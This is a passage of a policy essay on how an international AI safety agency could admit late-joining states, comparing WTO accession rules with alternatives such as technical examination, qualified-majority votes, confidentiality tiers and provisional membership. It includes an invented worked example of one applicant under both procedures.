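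Delay would help this applicant if the founders had already restricted their own developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Founders that stopped training and then negotiated at the WTO's pace would fall far behind long before the talks ended.

Founders would have more leverage if the applicant's developers depended on imported chips or foreign customers. Export controls and closed markets could then hurt both sides while they negotiated, and the terms would depend on which side lost more from another year without a deal. A state with its own chips, models and a large home market could hold out for better terms, as Russia, with its oil and gas, did in its WTO talks.

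A leading AI power could also start a rival organization. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest existing rules. A WTO applicant had no other world trade organization to turn to. If demands on a leading AI power drive it away, the founders could therefore lose other members too. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by making both leading AI powers founders, calling them "essential stakeholders". That is probably more realistic than expecting either to accept terms the other has written.

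### A state with data centres or chip suppliers

A country can be important to AI without training leading models. It may host large data centres, as the United Arab Emirates does, or have companies that make chips or chipmaking machines, as Taiwan and the Netherlands do. Applicants that host data centres would bargain from a very different position than applicants whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines.

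A country whose data centres run on imported chips depends on whoever licenses the exports. The founders could make further deliveries conditional on inspections, a register of customers and a ban on unapproved training runs. If the talks failed, existing chips would keep working but fall behind newer ones, so this applicant has a strong reason to settle. Its best alternative is a separate deal with a chip-exporting government, which in the short term may be worth more to it than membership.

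Delay in admitting a country would still be a serious problem for the founders, because a foreign company could rent data centres there for training that its own government forbids. Even a country with no AI developers could therefore become a gap in the rules. The founders' most urgent demand would be to know who uses the country's computers and for what. Other demands, such as adopting the founders' copyright or investment rules, would do little to close the gap and could prolong the talks.

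A country that supplies chips or the products needed to make them is harder to pressure, because the founders need what it sells. The scheme proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on the concentrated chip supply chain to track new chips, so it would be much weaker if a major supplier stayed out. A supplier country could ask for a council seat or for compensation for lost sales. Once it joined, it would also have a commercial interest in admitting more customers on easy terms.

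An AI agency open only to states might have no way to admit Taiwan, which China claims as part of its territory. The WTO avoided this problem because Article XII also admits customs territories, so Taiwan was able to join without the members having to agree that it was a state. The agency's founders could take the same approach and base membership on whether an applicant controls its own rules on AI and chips.

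### A state with neither

Most countries have no leading AI developers, large data centres or important chip companies. In the simple model, founders lose almost nothing by making these countries wait. If such a state's *E* were $10 million a year, founders could justify holding out for 20 years to win a demand worth $200 million. Seychelles waited about that long to join the WTO. The states that add least to the danger could therefore face the longest talks, even if nobody intended it.

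*E* might not stay so low, for two reasons. First, AI is getting cheaper. At the rate cited by Ho and colleagues, tenfold every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. Second, developers could move to a country outside the agency if the rules elsewhere became strict. If *E* did rise, founders that had waited until the state had something to regulate would have to offer it more to join.

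Small states want help more than market access. In The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian calls for small island states to take part in global AI initiatives from the outset. He warns that access to technology will mean little without the capacity to use it. Small states need legal capacity too, and a government with few technical staff could struggle to answer hundreds of accession questions about chips it doesn't have.

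Such a state can offer the founders little they lack, apart from its vote in other organizations and a promise not to host unregulated AI. The state gives up little by making that promise now, and the promise could be valuable later, so both sides have reason to agree on it early. In return, the founders could provide rented computing power, perhaps through the regional pools proposed in Barbados. Inspectors could then monitor one shared facility instead of small clusters in a dozen countries. The users would still depend on whoever controlled the pool, so they would have good reason to seek a say in how it was run and when its operators could cut them off.

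## Which parts of the WTO procedure an AI agency could use

None of the 15 articles in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is about accession. If governments founded an agency on such a text, they would have to improvise a procedure when the first new country applied to join. The WTO's procedure would be an obvious model, but an AI agency would need to change much of it, because governments developed it for trade, where applicants have fewer secrets and delay usually does less harm.

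### Who examines the applicant

An AI agency could examine applicants through a group open to all members, like a WTO working party. Each member could then raise the risks it cared about, and members would probably trust the result more because they had taken part. But a founder could also join the group to delay a commercial rival, as Neumayer argues WTO members do. Each extra delegation would also increase the risk of the applicant's secrets leaking.

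The alternative is a standing technical body. Scher and colleagues propose one with divisions for tracking chips, checking what people use them for and controlling research, among others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause the development of models with unacceptable risks. Either kind of body could ask every applicant the same questions and build expertise from one accession to the next.

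Specialists can count chips and check whether a regulator has the powers it needs, but they can't certify that a country's AI is safe. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Just rewording a test's prompts can change the results significantly. How much of the remaining risk to accept is therefore a political decision, so it makes sense for the technical body to establish the facts and draft the terms, and for the members to vote on those terms.

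Members could still interfere with the examination. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. A single member could therefore stop an examination for reasons unrelated to AI, much as the United States kept the WTO from examining Iran. Founders could prevent this by letting the technical body examine any applicant and report its findings without the members' consent.

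### Questions about secret facilities

Written questions from members, as in the WTO, would work well for an applicant's AI laws, its penalties and the powers of its regulator. They would work badly for the locations of its chips, the customers of its data centres and its defences against theft. Spies in any member country could use the replies. The agency could instead limit access according to how sensitive the information is:

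| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Laws, penalties and regulator's powers | All members |
| Location and number of chips, names of customers | Technical body |
| Training code and data | Inspectors, at the facility |

Scher and colleagues propose something similar for training runs. The technical body's staff would get supervised access to the data, the facility would log what they looked at, and inspectors could not take storage devices away.

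Members would then have to trust findings they could not check. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bars the agency from sharing information about declared training runs unless it finds a violation. It must then give all members enough information to judge for themselves. Under the later draft, the agency shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that they can make their own checks. A late joiner would probably prefer the earlier rule, but the two leading AI powers are unlikely to rely on evidence they can't see.

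As a compromise, a member that doubts a reply could ask for an inspection by people whom both it and the applicant accept. The earlier draft requires this kind of joint approval for "challenge inspections" (short-notice visits to suspected sites).

Applicants would also worry that a list of their data centres could be used to choose targets for attack. Scher and colleagues would allow members, as a last resort, to use military force against facilities being used to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips anyway, so the list would reveal most about smaller sites. Founders could promise not to attack declared sites while the applicant cooperated, though a government that distrusted them might not believe the promise.

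### Bilateral deals and unrelated demands

An AI agency could settle inspections in a single negotiation, based on the technical body's draft, rather than in a bilateral deal with each member, because the same safety rules protect all members. Bilateral deals would still make sense for things that one member supplies, such as chips or rented computing power.

Founders would also have to decide whether to bar demands unrelated to AI safety. Davis and Wilf argue that discretionary entry rules let members recruit some countries for foreign policy reasons. With the same discretion, a founder of an AI agency could ask an unfriendly applicant for longer copyright terms or support at the United Nations. To prevent this, the agency could require any member making a demand to identify a risk from AI and explain how meeting the demand would reduce it. The technical body would reject demands that failed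 this test.

A ban on unrelated demands would do little if each member had a veto, because a member could vote against the applicant without giving its real reason. The ban might also prevent useful bargains, such as the European Union's exchange with Russia over the Kyoto Protocol. The agency could keep unrelated terms out of its own documents, but it couldn't stop governments from bargaining privately. Letting members outvote a single objector would do more to weaken such demands.

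### Standard or tailored terms

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier model a founder that must offer other states something to get them to join. Making every state the same offer takes little negotiation, but the offer must be generous enough for the most reluctant state, so the others get more than they needed to join. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". Tailoring the offer to each state avoids this surplus but requires more negotiations.

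Suppose nine states would each join for $10 million worth of computing power and a tenth only for $100 million, and that each agreement costs $5 million to negotiate:

| Approach | Computing power | Negotiation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to all ten | $1,000 million | $5 million | $1,005 million |
| Ten separate deals | $190 million | $50 million | $240 million |
| Standard offer plus one extra deal | $190 million | $10 million | $200 million |

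The mixed approach is cheapest. Leaving out the tenth state would save another $105 million, and founders in the model do exclude the most expensive states. But this would be risky for an AI agency, because the most reluctant state might also be the most dangerous. Tailored offers also give every applicant a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

The model covers what members receive, but their obligations could also combine standard and tailored parts. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI agency could likewise use one short protocol for all late joiners and add an annex for each country's data centres. A standard text would also reduce the risk of drafting accidents like the one Qin suspects in China's clause on export taxes.

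### Consensus or a qualified majority

Powerful states can benefit from letting every member veto an applicant, although a weak member can then demand a favour in return for its consent. The usual explanation is that powerful states accept unanimity to make an institution more legitimate, even if it then works less well. *Accession Rules for International Institutions* (Schneider and Urpelainen 2012) shows that unanimity can also help them get stronger reforms.

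In the model, the applicant doesn't know how firmly the weak members will insist on reform. If membership is valuable enough, the applicant makes ambitious reforms to be safe. In an invented example, modest reforms lower the applicant's payoff by 2 and satisfy the powerful members, while ambitious reforms lower it by 5 and satisfy everyone. The applicant sees a 30 percent chance that a weak member would block its entry after modest reforms.

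| Value of membership | Expected gain from modest reforms | Gain from ambitious reforms | Applicant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 | 20 − 5 = 15 | Ambitious |
| 8 | 0.7 × 8 − 2 = 3.6 | 8 − 5 = 3 | Modest |

If the powerful members could admit the applicant by majority vote, the applicant would choose modest reforms whether membership was worth 20 or 8. Under unanimity, it makes ambitious reforms when membership is worth 20, and the powerful members benefit without having to demand them. When membership is worth only 8, the applicant takes the gamble and has a 30 percent chance of staying out.

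The argument depends on the applicant having to choose its reforms before it knows what members will accept. But WTO applicants learn much from members' questions and can make concessions in steps, as Comoros did over rice. Members can also use the veto for purposes other than reform, as Georgia did. An earlier version, Schneider and Urpelainen (2009), found the predictions consistent with the growth of the WTO, the European Union and NATO. This is weak support, because ambitious reforms in these organizations could also result from members simply asking for more.

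For an AI agency, unanimity would work best on applicants that badly needed the founders' chips or markets. A country with its own chips and leading AI models would be more like the applicant for which membership is worth 8, so the founders would risk losing the state they most wanted to regulate.

A member of the European Union can block an applicant at more than one point. The EU's founding treaties require unanimity at the key steps of enlargement (Institut für Europäische Politik 2026). Applicants must then wait for their accession treaties to be ratified, which Lehne (2026), in *EU Integration Without Ratification?*, treats as a further hurdle. An AI agency could at least avoid this last stage, as the WTO does, by requiring only a vote from its existing members.

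A qualified majority would remove most vetoes. For example, the agency could admit an applicant if 30 of its 40 members agreed and those 30 hosted at least three-quarters of the members' monitored computing power. Any country with more than a quarter of that computing power could still block the decision, and the leading AI powers would probably insist on being able to do so. In the earlier draft treaty, most decisions need only a majority of a 15-seat council, so eight members could outvote both the United States and China.

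A non-application rule like the WTO's would only partly protect members that were outvoted on admitting a newcomer. They could withhold their own chips and models from the newcomer, but they could not suspend its safety rules for themselves alone.

### Starting with a few committed states

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that an organization tends to achieve deeper cooperation if a few committed states start it and others join later. In their model, states differ in how much they want to cooperate, and members vote on one policy that binds them all, with a two-thirds majority needed to change it.

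Suppose there are eleven states and eleven possible levels of AI regulation, with level 1 the strictest. State 1 prefers level 1, state 2 prefers level 2, and so on. The states begin at level 11, the loosest, and vote to tighten the rules one level at a time.

If all eleven states are founders, a change needs eight votes. The members tighten the rules to level 8 and stop, because only seven states want to go further. If only states 1 to 5 are founders, a change needs four votes, and they reach level 4. When the other six states join later, seven of the eleven members want looser rules, but they need eight votes. The rules stay at level 4, although the members and their preferences are the same as in the first case.

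If a simple majority could change the rules, the advantage of starting small would disappear once everyone had joined. The five founders would choose level 3, and the full membership would then loosen the rules to level 6. Founders that plan to start small should therefore make it hard for later members to loosen the rules, or admit states only once they want similar rules.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) objects that the result depends on having one policy for all members. If states can accept different levels, a reluctant newcomer need not weaken anyone else's obligations, and founders should invite widely. The Montreal Protocol, for example, did not hold all its members to the same limit, and they accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals when it took effect in 1989. Gilligan also criticizes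 the voting model for ignoring that states may refuse to join or may cheat. States 10 and 11 might well prefer to stay out of an agency with rules at level 4.

Which argument applies to an AI agency depends on the rule. Members could contribute different amounts to the budget or have different numbers of inspections. A ban on dangerous training runs is harder to vary between members, because one country with a looser limit could attract all the developers that wanted to exceed the stricter one. So the case for starting small is stronger if the agency's main purpose is to enforce such a ban, provided the few founders include the states with the leading developers. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect large groups to have trouble agreeing on deep cooperation in their first trade agreement but not in later ones, which gives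 some further support for starting small.

A two-thirds rule could also weaken AI regulation over time. A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable AI as developers learn to train better models with less of it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise such limits as often as every couple of months, which would be difficult if eight of eleven members had to agree each time. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

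### Extra obligations for late joiners

Late joiners may pose risks that the founders don't. For example, if the founders' companies train AI mainly in their own data centres, the founders' rules might not require a register of customers who rent computing power. A country that rents out computing power would need one, so its terms of entry could include that extra obligation.

The trade gains that Allee and Scalera found after rigorous WTO accessions are weak evidence that an AI agency should set demanding entry terms. A country that cuts its tariffs gets cheaper imports, whereas one that restricts its data centres bears most of the cost and shares the safety benefit with the world.

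A rule that binds only newcomers also gives them a reason to stay out or join a rival organization that is easier to enter, such as WAICO. Even if an applicant accepts the rule, its officials may enforce it carelessly if they resent it. These drawbacks matter most for states with good alternatives, which are often the states whose membership would reduce the danger most.

The founders could reduce the problem by tying an extra obligation to a risk instead of a country. For example, they could require a customer register from every member that rents more than 10,000 chips' worth of computing power to foreign companies. Founders above that limit would have the same duty, so they would be less likely to propose one they would not want to carry out themselves. They could still set the limit so that only the applicant exceeded it, but they would have to defend that number openly, and the rule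 would cover any founder that later grew past it.

Extra obligations should also have end dates, and the text should specify which rule applies afterwards, to avoid another dispute like the one over China's anti-dumping clause. A fixed date alone is a crude solution for safety rules, because the danger may last longer than the negotiators expected. Members could instead review the obligation every three years, the interval Scher and colleagues propose for reviewing their whole agreement.

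If members decide by consensus and a rule lapses unless everyone renews it, the new member can end it alone. If the rule instead continues until everyone agrees to end it, one hostile founder could make it permanent. It would be safer to let the rule lapse unless a qualified majority renewed it, without counting the new member's vote.

### Deadlines

WTO accession talks have no deadline, but the draft AI agreements set many for their members. Scher and colleagues would give members 120 days to register their large chip clusters and require an update at least every 90 days. Members would have five days to answer a concern about their compliance, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An AI agency could set similar deadlines for applicants and for the members that question them.

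An AI agency would also need to decide what happens when someone misses a deadline. If applicants were admitted whenever members failed to respond in time, a busy agency could let in a dangerous state by accident, but if they were rejected, founders could keep them out by doing nothing. The earlier draft treaty treats a proposed training run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency may extend that period as often as it likes.

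In accession talks, a missed deadline could move the process to the next stage without settling the outcome. Late questions would lapse unless the technical body adopted them, and the terms would go to a vote on a fixed date. An applicant that missed its own deadlines would lose benefits until it caught up. For small states with few specialists, the time limit should start only after the agency has sent people to help.

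### Provisional membership

The Jacques Delors Institute's *The accession treaty to the European Union* (2026) describes how the EU, under geopolitical pressure, could grant countries a political and potentially reversible form of membership before they comply with EU law. Candidates have traditionally had to comply before joining. The Institute asks whether the change would discourage new members from adopting all of the EU's rules.

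Provisional membership would suit an AI agency better than it would suit the WTO, because inspections could begin at once. The applicant would sign the standard protocol, declare its data centres and admit inspectors. In return, it could rent computing power, but it could not vote until it became a full member. It would also need the right to buy chips from members, because the earlier draft treaty sets a presumption that the agency will refuse sales to outsiders.

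An applicant content with these benefits might never finish the remaining reforms. The agency could limit provisional membership to 18 months and add benefits as the applicant completed each step. It could also end the rental of computing power if the applicant stopped cooperating.

Provisional members would need mild terms for leaving. Scher and colleagues would require a withdrawing member to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Few governments would accept that for a trial period, so a provisional member should only have to return what it got from the agency. The founders would then risk a state leaving with its own chips intact, but the state would have had those chips without provisional membership too.

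Inspections don't have to depend on membership. Scher and colleagues explain that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### One applicant under two procedures

In this invented example, a country has three data centres, each with computing power equal to 40,000 H100 chips, and rents most of this power to foreign companies. On 1 March 2029 it applies to join an agency with 40 members. The dates below for the WTO-style procedure are based on average WTO accession times, and the revised procedure combines the changes suggested above.

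| | WTO-style procedure | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Application, 1 March 2029 | A letter | A letter, the signed standard protocol and consent to inspections |
| Examination | Working party open to all members | Technical body |
| First full description | Memorandum on AI laws and policies, March 2031 | List of the three sites, 10 April 2029; register of all large chip clusters, 29 June 2029 |
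| Members' questions | First replies by March 2032, then more rounds without limit | Close on 1 September 2029 |
| Draft terms | Working party report and 12 bilateral deals, 2037 | Factual report and annex for the three sites, 1 December 2029 |
| Decision | Consensus, with entry in mid-2038 | Vote on 1 March 2030, with six months left for ratification |
| Duty to admit inspectors | From entry, unless the applicant agrees earlier | From 1 March 2029 |
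| Customer register | For the applicant only, with no end date | For every member above the limit, lapsing on 1 March 2033 unless members renew it |

Suppose one founder also wants the applicant to extend its copyright terms. In the WTO-style procedure, the founder can withhold consent until the applicant agrees. In the revised procedure, the technical body rejects the demand as unrelated to safety. The founder can still vote against admission, but 30 other members can admit the applicant if they host enough of the computing power.

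Suppose the applicant's register lists 120,000 chips, but export records show that it received 126,000. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training, which they calculate 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach. At the same efficiency, the 6,000 missing chips would reach it in about two days. Under the revised procedure, the technical body would notice the gap in the summer of 2029, suspend the rented computing power and send inspectors to look for the chips. In the WTO-style procedure, members could ask about the missing chips, but they might wait years for an answer and would have no right to check it.

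The revised procedure leaves the applicant less room to bargain, and a country that didn't need the agency's benefits could refuse to sign the protocol. The timetable is also ambitious, since even the Kyrgyz Republic took 2.8 years to join the WTO. But delaying the vote until 2032 would not interrupt the inspections that began in March 2029, if the applicant kept cooperating and members extended its provisional status.
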